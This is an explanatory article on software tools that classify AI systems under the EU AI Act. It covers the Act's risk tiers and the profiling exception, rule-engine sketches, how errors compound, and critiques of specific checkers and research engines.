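# Using software to classify AI systems under the law, and how it fails

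## What the law asks for and what the software does

A *checker* is software that collects facts about an AI system and returns its legal category, or *legal tier*, often with a list of the duties that come with it. The best-known checkers classify systems under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 statute that sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the people who make and use the riskier ones.

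A product manager might use a checker to classify recruitment software that their company sells. The software scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applications for a recruiter, who decides whom to invite. The manager answers a dozen questions, saying among other things that the system doesn't identify people by their faces, isn't part of a medical device, and doesn't make decisions about applicants, since the recruiter does that. The manager also answers that the system's task is only preparatory, which seems fair to them. The checker shows "not high-risk", and the manager saves the result as a PDF and continues with the launch.

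That label is very probably wrong. The mistake involves an exception to an exception, so explaining it requires going through the Act's categories.

### The tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the general public, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibits, such as social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to also prohibit AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

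High-risk systems come next, and most of the Act's duties apply to them. The *provider* is the party that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. It has to run a risk management process, govern its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment before sale. The *deployer*, the party that uses the system professionally, has its own, shorter list of duties.

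A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), covers AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, shows that the legislature has since narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that serves only user assistance, performance, convenience or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not count unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

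Article 6(2) instead classifies systems by the specific uses listed in Annex III. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts eight areas in that list, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the manager's product is high-risk unless an exception applies.

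Something might. Article 6(3) is a *derogation*, an exception that takes a system out of a tier it would otherwise be in. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act gives four conditions, any one of which is enough to bring the derogation into play:

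- the provider intends the system for a narrow procedural task;
- the system improves the result of something a person has already finished;
- the system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not there to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- the system does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the Annex III use cases.

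The manager's answer about preparatory work presumably referred to the last of these. But Article 6(3) ends with an exception that makes an Annex III system always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Profiling there means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and the GDPR lists performance at work as an example. Scoring applicants against a job description is hard to describe as anything but profiling. The manager's answer may have been true, but it doesn't change the classification. Either the checker had no question about profiling, or the question's wording led the manager to think it was about something else, such as police work or targeted advertising.

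According to Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the transparency duties in Article 50 cover systems that interact directly with people, systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, deep fakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Commission's pyramid shows "limited risk" as a separate level below high risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, leave it out of their pyramid because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level. Emotion recognition appears both in Annex III and among the Article 50 duties, so one system can be subject to both sets of duties, and software that assigns only one of four labels cannot show this.

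All other systems are minimal risk. The Act imposes no specific requirements on them and only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, but providers and deployers of systems in every tier have a general duty to support the AI literacy of their staff.

### Purpose and capability

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are not covered by this scheme. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, states that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. This distinction is the most useful one for judging what a checker can do.

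Every model provider has documentation duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Classification therefore starts from a number that the provider can look up or estimate, although the provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

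An AI system's tier depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for this is in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation, so a sentence in a brochure can affect the tier more than anything in the code.

Emotion recognition, which Gasiola and colleagues also use as an example, can fall into different legal categories depending on its purpose. Article 5 prohibits an employer from using it to see whether staff are bored. If the same employer uses the same software for medical or safety reasons, the prohibition does not apply, and Gasiola and colleagues would class the system as high-risk. Language models can fall into an even wider range of categories. One model can summarise meeting notes in a minimal-risk product and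 score job applicants in a high-risk one, even when the prompt is the only technical difference between the two.

Suppose a company keeps a register of its AI systems and records *flags* for each one. A flag is a yes/no or multiple-choice fact that software can take as input. Flags such as "generates text", "processes images" and "recognises faces" are a decent start for classifying general-purpose models, but they leave out most of what determines a system's tier, namely who uses the system, on whom, and for which decision. A flag like "ranks job applicants" works much better for classifying systems because it records a use.

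The law classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, but some rules look beyond it. The profiling exception depends on what a system does, whatever its provider meant it for, and so does the rule that a component whose failure would endanger people is a safety component. The new prohibitions on intimate images and abuse material also cover systems that nobody designed to produce such material, if their training, capabilities or user-facing functions make it a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A checker that asked only about purpose would miss all of these cases. It also needs flags for what a system does or could do, though classification depends mostly on the purpose flags, which are harder to fill in.

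### Who does the classifying

The provider usually classifies the system. No authority has to agree that a system is "not high-risk" before it goes on sale, but a provider who relies on the derogation must document its reasoning and register the system. A deployer can also become responsible for classification, because one who repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

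Gasiola and colleagues point out that this arrangement gives providers and deployers a reason to look for a lower tier, because duties grow with the tier. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a firm adjusts the measurable features of its system, or the way it measures risk, until the system falls in the tier the firm wants. They also note that the Commission has never published a method for calculating risk, which leaves firms plenty of room to do this. They argue from incentives and don't count how often it happens. The argument seems plausible, and a questionnaire makes risk hacking very easy, because the user can go back, change one answer and see the label change.

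The Commission appears to be aware of part of the problem. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the draft makes providers responsible for describing a clear and unambiguous intended purpose. That would make it harder for providers to rely on vague descriptions, but it would do less about a clear description that differs slightly from how customers use the product.

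### The dates in force and the missing guidelines

The July 2026 amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems and left most of the others alone.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Article 5 prohibitions in the original Act | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50 transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
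| New prohibitions on intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The legislature's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management.

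The postponed part of the Act includes Article 6, which contains the classification rules, except for the paragraph that orders the Commission to write guidelines. A "high-risk" result from a checker in December 2026 is therefore a forecast of the system's status a year or more later. That forecast also depends on when the system reached the market. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A checker's questions should therefore include when the first unit went on sale, as well as what the system is for.

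Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on how the classification rules work in practice, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Arendt's *AI Act* timeline lists the draft as three documents: one on general principles, one on Annex I and one on Annex III. The consultation closed on 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for the final text. No report of its adoption had appeared by early December.

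The general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so even the final version will not settle how the Act should be interpreted. The guidelines will still carry weight in practice. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* describes them as a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities should follow too. A checker built today encodes a draft interpretation of rules that do not yet apply.

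### Why firms use checkers, and what kinds there are

A free tool with a dozen questions is appealing because a legal opinion costs money and takes time. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, as the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation note, and most of those are micro or small enterprises, which seldom employ a lawyer, let alone one who knows product safety law. Large organisations, with hundreds of AI systems spread over many departments, want two similar systems to get the same answer no matter who fills in the form. These motives are largely inferred. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, a free tool from a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, is on a website with more than 150,000 users a month, but that figure covers the whole site and doesn't show who the users are.

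The same page cites a study that gives a better idea of the demand. appliedAI, a German initiative, classified 106 AI systems from companies and found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. The unclear ones were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The study used a draft of the Act, so the exact shares may have changed since. But if people classifying systems for a study cannot place two in five, a product manager will want help. The result also raises the awkward question of where a tool that always assigns a tier puts the unclear 40%.

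Checkers come in four main kinds.

A *branching questionnaire* chooses each question based on the earlier answers, so a user whose product has nothing to do with biometrics never sees the biometric questions. The Future of Life Institute's tool works this way, and its whole logic is available as a PDF flowchart. Such a form normally relies on a *rule engine*, software that applies fixed if-then rules to the flags, so the same flags always give the same tier. The European Commission has its own tool, the *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, which was still a beta version in April 2026. DSE, a consultancy that sells AI governance services, offers the *EU AI Act Risk Classifier* on the same site, a "short wizard" that returns prohibited, high, limited or minimal.

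A *fixed questionnaire* has the same questions for every user, often in a spreadsheet or a form inside compliance software. It takes longer to fill in, but it produces a complete record for each system, in a form that is easy to compare with the others. This suits an organisation with many AI systems.

With a *chatbot*, the user describes the system in ordinary language and a language model proposes the tier. The user can mention details that a form has no box for. But the model may give different answers to two descriptions of the same product, or even to the same description entered twice.

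A *technical analysis tool* examines an AI system's code, model and outputs instead of relying on what someone reports about them. It works well for questions about capability but poorly for questions about intended purpose, since scanning a language model will not reveal whether a customer plans to use it to rank job applicants.

The Future of Life Institute's public changelog shows what can go wrong in a careful checker. In March 2024 the developers fixed a bug that had kept deployers from seeing their obligations. Until April 2025 the form treated authorised representatives, who act in the EU for foreign providers, as providers. Until July 2025 it showed importers and distributors their obligations whether or not the system was high-risk. The July 2025 version is based on the June 2024 text of the Act, so it predates the new prohibitions, the narrower definition of a safety component and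 every postponed date. The Institute sensibly advises users to get professional legal advice as well, but many probably use the tool because they don't have such advice.

### Four names for what goes wrong

The manager's result is an example of *under-classification*, because the tool placed the system in a lower tier than the law requires. Job applicants bear much of the harm, since nobody has tested the scoring for bias or arranged proper oversight of it, and the applicants will probably never find out. *Over-classification* means placing a system in a higher tier than the law requires, so that the firm pays for assessments it does not need or drops a harmless product.

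*False assurance* is confidence in compliance that looks justified but that the underlying check does not support. For example, the saved PDF has a date, a list of answers and a result, so it will look like a finished assessment to a colleague who opens it a year later.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, either by acting on its errors or by missing what it fails to flag. It often leads to false assurance, but either can occur without the other. A manager who reads "not high-risk" and never wonders about profiling shows automation bias. But if the form has no question about profiling, even a manager who thinks hard about every question, and so shows no automation bias, ends up with an incorrect PDF.

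Over-classification gets less attention than under-classification, but it may not be rare. In a survey of 113 EU AI startups, also on the Future of Life Institute's page, 33% expected their systems to be high-risk, while the Commission had estimated that 5–15% of applications would face the stricter rules. The gap could exist because startups cluster in sensitive fields such as hiring and health, because the Commission's estimate was too low, or because many startups wrongly classified their systems as high-risk, at their own expense.

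## How a rule engine turns answers into a legal tier

The software behind a questionnaire is usually simple. It needs a list of facts to collect, rules for combining them, and a text to display for each result. A programmer could write a basic version in an afternoon, and the sketch below has about twenty lines. Deciding which facts to collect and how to word the questions is harder, because the rules can only use what the form has collected.

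### The list of flags

A *schema* is the list of flags that an engine accepts, with the permitted answers to each. To write one, developers must work out which facts a legal category depends on. *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023) identifies five for Annex III: the domain, the purpose, the system's capability, its user, and the people it affects. In the paper's example, a law enforcement authority uses behaviour analysis to assess the past criminal behaviour of suspects. The five facts together match a clause of Annex III, but no single one would be enough. For the product manager's recruitment software, the five answers would be employment, filtering job applications, ranking, employers, and applicants.

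Annex III covers only part of the classification. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) gives the full question list of a tool that also covers the rest, except for general-purpose models. Three of the eleven questions establish whether the Act applies. They concern the system's link to the EU, exclusions such as military and scientific use, and the definition of an AI system. The other eight deal with prohibited practices, product safety law, Annex III, the Article 6(3) conditions, profiling and the transparency duties.

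The tool has only eleven questions, but several are long checklists. To answer one of them, the user has to know whether any of 20 EU product safety laws requires an outside body to assess the product, and the practitioners who tried the tool often struggled with that.

### From flags to a tier

The sketch below reduces this to eight yes/no flags. `safety_product` stands for the whole Article 6(1) test, and `exempt_task` means at least one of the four Article 6(3) conditions applies.

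```
if not in_scope or not is_ai_system:
    return "outside the Act"                        (Articles 2, 3)

if prohibited_practice:
    return "prohibited"                             (Article 5)

results = empty list

if safety_product:
    add "high-risk"                                 (Article 6(1))

if annex_III_use:
    if exempt_task and not profiles_people:
        add "not high-risk: document and register"  (Article 6(3), 6(4))
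    else:
        add "high-risk"                             (Article 6(2))

if transparency_trigger:
    add "transparency duties"                       (Article 50)

if results is empty:
    add "minimal risk"

return results
```

The scope tests come first because the other questions matter only if the Act applies. *Most Companies Get Their EU AI Act Classification Wrong* (2026), a post by the compliance vendor Aguardic about its own free classifier, warns against relying on the single question "Do you do business in the EU?" A firm with no EU customers or offices would truthfully answer "no", but the Act still applies to it if people in the EU use its system's output.

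Most of the rules are *conjunctions*, meaning that several conditions must all be true. The `safety_product` flag combines at least three conditions: one of the listed laws covers the product, the AI is the product or a safety component of it, and an outside body has to assess the product. A real engine would give each condition its own flag. That makes the form longer, but each question is easier to answer, and a lawyer can later see which condition failed.

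The Annex III rule has an exception, which does not apply to systems that profile people. In code this takes one line with an `and not` in it, but that line also contains a legal interpretation. Article 6(3) has a general test, whether the system poses a significant risk of harm, as well as the four conditions. The sketch treats one ticked condition as enough for the exception, and the form by Schnitzer and colleagues likewise has no separate question about significant risk. That reading is defensible, but a developer had to choose it, and users will not see that anyone made a choice.

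A rule engine stops when it finds a prohibited practice, because listing the duties for a product that nobody may sell would be pointless. *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*, a 2025 workshop paper by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, also suggests that prohibited status should override high-risk status when a system meets both descriptions. But not every tool tests for both. ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, a checklist based on the 2023 work on Annex III, instead has a notice telling users to rule out prohibited practices before they start. Someone who skips the notice could get a list of high-risk duties for a banned product.

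Below the prohibited tier, the sketch collects every match instead of stopping at the first, because several can apply to the same system. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine. Schnitzer and colleagues allowed for such overlaps in their tool.

Each result comes with an article number, so a lawyer can trace it to a rule and check that rule against the law. The result for exempt systems also includes the duties to document and register. A tool that shortens this result to "not high-risk" leaves out those duties, which the provider must still carry out. A provider that misclassifies its system risks penalties, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems*.

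The sketch has no way to handle a question that the user cannot answer. Many programming languages treat an empty field as false, so a blank `profiles_people` would count as "no" and could let a system through the exemption. A safer engine would have a third value, "unknown", and would return "unresolved" whenever the tier depended on it. It could also return "unresolved" for the 40% of company systems that appliedAI could not classify. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) recommends something similar for checkers' reports, which would give the current conclusion, name the missing fact, and explain how the conclusion would change once someone supplies it.

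### One CV-ranking tool, two results

The manager's recruitment software is an AI system that the company sells in the EU. It does nothing that Article 5 prohibits and is not part of a regulated product. Ranking applicants is an Annex III use. The task is not narrowly procedural, because the ranking influences whom the recruiter invites, and scoring people against a job description is profiling. The software doesn't talk to applicants or generate content. Given these answers, the engine skips the exemption and returns "high-risk", citing Article 6(2).

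Now suppose a colleague fills in the same form. The colleague reasons that the software only sorts a list, which sounds like a narrow procedural task, and that it doesn't profile anyone because it compares documents. Only those two of the eight answers change. The engine returns "not high-risk: document and register", although nobody has changed the code or the product.

| Narrow procedural task? | Profiles people? | Result |
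|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | High-risk |
| Yes | Yes | High-risk |
| No | No | High-risk |
| Yes | No | Not high-risk: document and register |

Only the last combination gives the lower tier, so a single mistake on these two questions does no harm. This protection is weaker than it looks, because people who believe the software merely sorts will tend to get both answers wrong.

Developers could easily catch this case. If a user says in one answer that the system ranks job applicants and in another that it does not profile people, the form could show a warning and explain what profiling means in the GDPR. Tao and colleagues examined 12 public checkers and list missing input validation among the shortcomings they observed.

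### Repeating a wrong reading

A rule engine is consistent, so developers who find a mistake in a rule can fix it once and run a company's whole register again. This is an advantage over a chatbot, but consistency doesn't ensure that the results are correct, because the engine will apply a wrong rule just as consistently.

A rule engine returns what its developers wrote, which may differ from what the regulation says. Aguardic blurs this difference in a blog post. It correctly points out that its engine, unlike a language model, cannot invent article numbers, but it also claims that such an engine "can only return what the regulation actually says". The same post shows how developers could get the law wrong. In it, Aguardic describes a company that uses the language model Claude to power a hiring assistant as a deployer of a high-risk system. The company is not the provider of the *model*,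 but if it builds the assistant and sells it under its own name, the Act makes it the provider of the *system*, which has many more duties than a deployer. If Aguardic's code contains the same reading, every such company will get the deployer's shorter list of duties, with real article numbers attached.

Ordinary software tests don't help much with this, because they show that the code does what the developers expected, and that expectation may be wrong.

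### How wrong answers add up

Suppose each of the eight answers has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. To get the whole form right 95% of the time, users would need to get each question right about 99.4% of the time. The 95% is only an assumption, and real rates will differ a lot between questions. Nearly everyone knows whether their product is on sale in the EU, but far fewer know what the GDPR means by profiling.

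A third of the forms would then contain a mistake, but a third of the tiers would not be wrong, because many mistakes make no difference to the tier. Take the CV-ranking tool, whose correct tier is high-risk, and change one answer at a time. Four of the eight changes alter the tier:

- a wrong "no" to `in_scope` or `is_ai_system` takes the product outside the Act;
- a wrong "no" to `annex_III_use` makes it minimal risk;
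- a wrong "yes" to `prohibited_practice` bans it.

The other four changes leave the product high-risk, although two of them add duties that don't apply to it. Across all combinations of changes, with the same 5% error rate, the sketch returns "high-risk" about 81% of the time, too low a result about 14% of the time, and "prohibited" about 5% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. Both answers would be wrong in one run out of 400 if mistakes about `exempt_task` and `profiles_people` were independent, but in one run out of 40 if half of the people who wrongly claim the exemption also wrongly deny the profiling. Commercial pressure would also make errors occur together, since a user hoping for a lower tier has a reason to lean towards "no" on most questions.

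### Other ways to build the engine

Schnitzer and colleagues built a decision tree, the usual logic of a branching questionnaire. A tree is quick to fill in, and anyone can print it and follow a path through it. But an early mistake hides later questions. A user who wrongly answers that no Annex III use applies will never see the profiling question, and so gets no second chance to notice the mistake. Trees are also awkward to maintain. In April 2025 the Future of Life Institute substantially reordered its form to prevent bugs in edge cases, and moved the high-risk questions much earlier.

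#### Rules as shared data

Golpayegani and colleagues instead used the semantic web, a family of standards for publishing facts in a form that any compatible program can process. They store a system's description as linked statements, such as "this chatbot has the capability impersonation" and "impersonation is a deceptive technique". The rules are in separate files and match patterns in those statements. The group's shared vocabulary, *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, has entries for job application filtering and for evaluating job candidates, so two companies can describe similar products in the same terms. Outsiders can also inspect the rules, which is difficult when a vendor builds them into its own program.

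Inspecting the rules can show where they may differ from the law. Article 5 prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The 2025 paper's rule for this prohibition requires the severity of the harm to be "extremely high". That looks stricter than "significant", so a system whose owner had recorded only "high" severity would escape the rule. The paper does note that lawyers and policymakers still need to check its interpretation.

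The paper prints this rule in two languages, N3 and SHACL, and the two versions treat missing information in opposite ways. In N3, a missing fact stops the rule from applying, so a system with an incomplete description passes as not prohibited. SHACL's class conditions test only values that are present, so the printed version would report a system as prohibited if its description left out the capability, the affected people and the risk. The false alarm is probably the less harmful mistake, but neither version properly handles facts that aren't known yet.

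#### Combining data from a supply chain

A company that builds on someone else's model often cannot answer questions about the training data. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by splitting the form. The provider fills in a card about the whole product, and each supplier fills in one about its own dataset or model. The cards are plain text files of attributes and values. An if-then program combines them, uses a few characteristics of the whole product to work out which requirements of the Act apply, and checks the product and its parts against those requirements. It then predicts whether the product complies, which goes further than assigning a tier.

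This puts each question to the people most likely to know the answer, but it also requires many more answers. Marino and colleagues mention Apple's OpenELM language model, which had four training datasets, one of them a combination of 22 others. With 40 flags, each right 95% of the time, the chance that all are correct is about 13%. A false value on a popular model's card would also end up in the assessment of every product built on that model, and the companies building those products may be unable to inspect the model.

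The paper discusses possible ways to verify the cards, such as cryptographic proofs and evaluation results signed by the platform that ran them, but leaves these to future work. The design is appealing, but the paper gives no evidence of how often the system's predictions are right and leaves that measurement to future work too.

#### Graded confidence instead of yes or no

Users are often only fairly sure of an answer. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (Laabs, 2026) tests an engine that accepts a confidence between 0 and 1 for each condition. The engine has 14 rules built from 22 conditions. A rule applies when the combined confidence in its conditions exceeds 0.5, and the engine assigns the highest tier among the rules that apply. These numbers measure how certain each fact is, unlike the points that Canada's official questionnaire adds up, which measure how harmful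 the system might be.

The study compares three formulas, known as t-norms, for combining confidences. The *product* formula multiplies them. The *Gödel* formula takes the lowest one. The *Łukasiewicz* formula adds two confidences and subtracts 1, with a floor of zero, then repeats this with the result and each remaining confidence in turn.

One test case is a traffic management system with an emergency override. The confidence is 0.93 that the system is critical infrastructure, 0.88 that it is a safety component and 0.61 that it decides autonomously. Laabs had labelled it high-risk. The table shows the system's score under each formula, then the results for all 1,035 test descriptions.

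| Formula | Score of the traffic system | Accuracy, all cases | Missed cases | Over-classified cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.42 | 78.5% | 223 | 0 |
| Product | 0.499 | 81.2% | 195 | 0 |
| Gödel | 0.61 | 84.5% | 152 | 8 |

With the product formula, the traffic system misses the high-risk cut-off by a thousandth and drops all the way to minimal risk. Graded inputs don't help much if the output is still a single label with a hard cut-off. Multiplying the scores also makes a rule harder to satisfy the more conditions it has. Three conditions at 0.8 each give 0.51 and the rule applies, but adding a fourth at 0.8 lowers the score to 0.41 and it doesn't.

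The accuracy figures measure only how well each formula reproduces one person's judgement under favourable conditions. Laabs, an engineer at the company that built the engine, assigned all the correct tiers without independent legal review, and the confidence scores are curated rather than taken from real documentation. Laabs acknowledges this and calls the study a pilot. The paper also reports missed cases as a share of all 1,035 descriptions, about 15% to 22%, although roughly a third of the descriptions were minimal risk and could not be missed. The engine missed between 22% and 32% of the descriptions that belonged in a higher tier.

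Laabs concludes that incomplete rules matter more than the choice of formula, and the CV-ranking tool supports this. The engine's employment rule has three conditions: an employment context, recruitment or promotion, and an automated decision. But Annex III covers systems for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, whether or not the decision is automated. With confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3 in the three conditions, all three formulas score the tool below 0.5, so the engine classifies it as minimal risk unless another rule applies.

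Most of the missed cases that Laabs inspected had a low score for automated decisions because a person made the final decision. Laabs attributes these misses to experts applying proportionality beyond the rule's conditions. At least for employment, a simpler explanation is that the rule contains a condition that the law does not, which no formula for combining confidences can fix.

### Inside one open-source engine

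The EU AI Act Compliance Kit (2026) is a free Python package that classifies AI systems, generates checklists and writes reports. The user describes the system in a text file. Going by the format in the kit's guide, *Custom System Descriptors*, the central part of the file for the CV-ranking tool would look like this:

```
use_cases:
  - domain: employment
    description: "Ranks job applications for a recruiter."
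    autonomous_decision: false
    impacts_fundamental_rights: true
```

The last line is an odd flag because the user must first decide whether the system affects fundamental rights, which is close to the legal question they wanted the software to help with.

The documented schema has no field for recording whether the system profiles people, whether an Article 6(3) condition applies, whether the user is a provider or a deployer, or whether the AI is part of a product under Annex I. A rule could find these facts only by searching the free-text descriptions for keywords. The `domain` field has ten permitted values, which include content moderation, though it is not an Annex III area, and omit the Annex III areas of migration and the administration of justice. Software that assesses visa applications would have to go under "other".

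The kit has a command that validates the file, but the documented requirements are mostly about form. The system description, for instance, must have at least ten characters, so "My AI tool" is just long enough. The entry `documentation: true` records only the user's claim that documentation exists.

The project page of the EU AI Act Compliance Kit correctly lists a sample hiring tool as high-risk. It lists a sample chatbot as "minimal", even though the kit has a "limited" tier and Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people. A separate command checks for these duties and may well flag them, but a user who looks only at the tier would not find out about them.

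Developers can also run the kit automatically whenever someone proposes a change to a product's code. It always blocks the change if the system is prohibited. If the system is high-risk, it blocks the change only if the team has switched that option on and at least one requirement is marked "non-compliant". Requirements marked "partial" or "not assessed" don't count. This policy, which is set in one line of configuration, would give a team false assurance. A high-risk system would pass even if nobody had assessed any of its requirements, and the team would see the same result as for a system that met them all. The project does warn that its output is not legal advice, and it is an early release that anyone can read and correct, which is more than most commercial tools offer.

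### Where each failure starts

Some failures start when a careful user misunderstands a question. Schnitzer and colleagues watched several participants answer the question about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. Confusing wording can make this worse. For example, Tao and colleagues found a yes/no question with a double negative in one checker.

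Other errors arise when the law changes after the developers have finished their work. The web page for *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, the vocabulary that VAIR extends, lists an exception for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. That wording comes from a draft of the Act. The Future of Life Institute removed a notice about this exception from its checker in March 2024, but the AIRO page still has the exception, near a figure whose caption refers to the final version of the Act. A further amendment in July made eleven changes, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and expanded the list of prohibited practices from eight to ten. An engine that still has only eight can return "minimal risk" for products covered by the two new prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026.

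The product can change as well. Golpayegani and colleagues recommend revisiting the decision when any of their five facts changes or when the Commission amends Annex III. This is sensible, but someone has to rerun the engine, and the people who change a product are seldom the ones who filled in the form.

Finally, a reader can misunderstand a correct result. Tao and colleagues quote a report that tells its user they "will likely need to" do one thing and "will also need to" do another, so it is hard to tell whether the second duty is more certain than the first. They also found compliance scores that were calculated from the user's own answers but that a reader could easily mistake for test results.

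| Failure | Where it enters | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing flag | The schema | No documented field for profiling in the EU AI Act Compliance Kit | Comparing the schema with every condition in the law |
| Misread question | The user's answer | Thinking of possible misuse instead of intended use, as in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues | Examples next to the question; a second person answering separately |
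| Wrong rule | The code | An employment rule that requires an automated decision, as in Laabs's engine | Legal review of each rule; test cases labelled by outside lawyers |
| Outdated law | The rules, after an amendment | The "purely accessory" exception on the AIRO page | A legal version date on every result; a new run after each amendment |
| Changed system | The product, after the run | Customers start ranking applicants with software sold for formatting CVs | A new run whenever the purpose, users or affected people change |
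| Misread output | The reader | Taking "not high-risk" to mean "no duties" | A result that lists the remaining duties and the open questions |

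## Whether legal categories can be written as code: arguments and experiments

More careful developers could probably have avoided some of the failures in the last section by giving the schema a field for profiling and keeping the "automated decision" condition out of the employment rule. But programmers have been turning statutes into software since at least the 1980s, and critics have argued for nearly as long that part of a statute's meaning can't be written as code, however careful the programmers are. If the critics are right, no amount of testing would stop the software from assigning some wrong tiers.

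### The case for encoding

In 1983 researchers at Imperial College London translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a set of logical rules. The Act defines citizenship mostly through concrete facts, such as where and when people were born and who their parents were. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turned its first clause into a rule that looks roughly like this:

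```
x is a British citizen if
    x was born in the UK on or after the day the Act took effect
    and a parent of x was then a citizen or settled in the UK
```

Writing the rules as code exposed details that are easy to miss when reading the Act. Under the Act, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, but a later marriage can make a child legitimate. The program therefore had to record the date from which someone counts as a parent, which meant revising every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they had expected, and suggested that drafters could use such a program to test rules before they come into force.

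The Act also has vague conditions, such as being of good character, which appear only at the lowest level of detail. The program does not define these conditions. It assumes that they hold and attaches them to the answer, so Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. A checker built this way would have shown the product manager that the CV-ranking software is not high-risk *if* its task is preparatory and it does not profile people, but the manager's checker dropped those conditions and showed only the label.

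The program handled missing facts less well. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that the program treats a statement as false if it cannot establish that it is true. That roughly suits one clause of the Act, under which a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. The same assumption would be a bad one for the AI Act's question about profiling.

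Statutes tend to state a general rule first and then its exceptions, and logicians have developed notations for this. In the one that Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, use, a rule normally holds but gives way to a stronger rule with the opposite conclusion. The AI Act's exception to an exception fits it well:

```
r1: annex_III_use                      => high-risk
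r2: annex_III_use and exempt_task      => not high-risk
r3: annex_III_use and profiles_people  => high-risk

r2 overrides r1; r3 overrides r2
```

This gives the same results as the `and not` in the earlier sketch, but each line now corresponds to one provision, so a lawyer can check the lines one at a time. If the legislature repealed the profiling exception, a developer would only need to delete `r3`.

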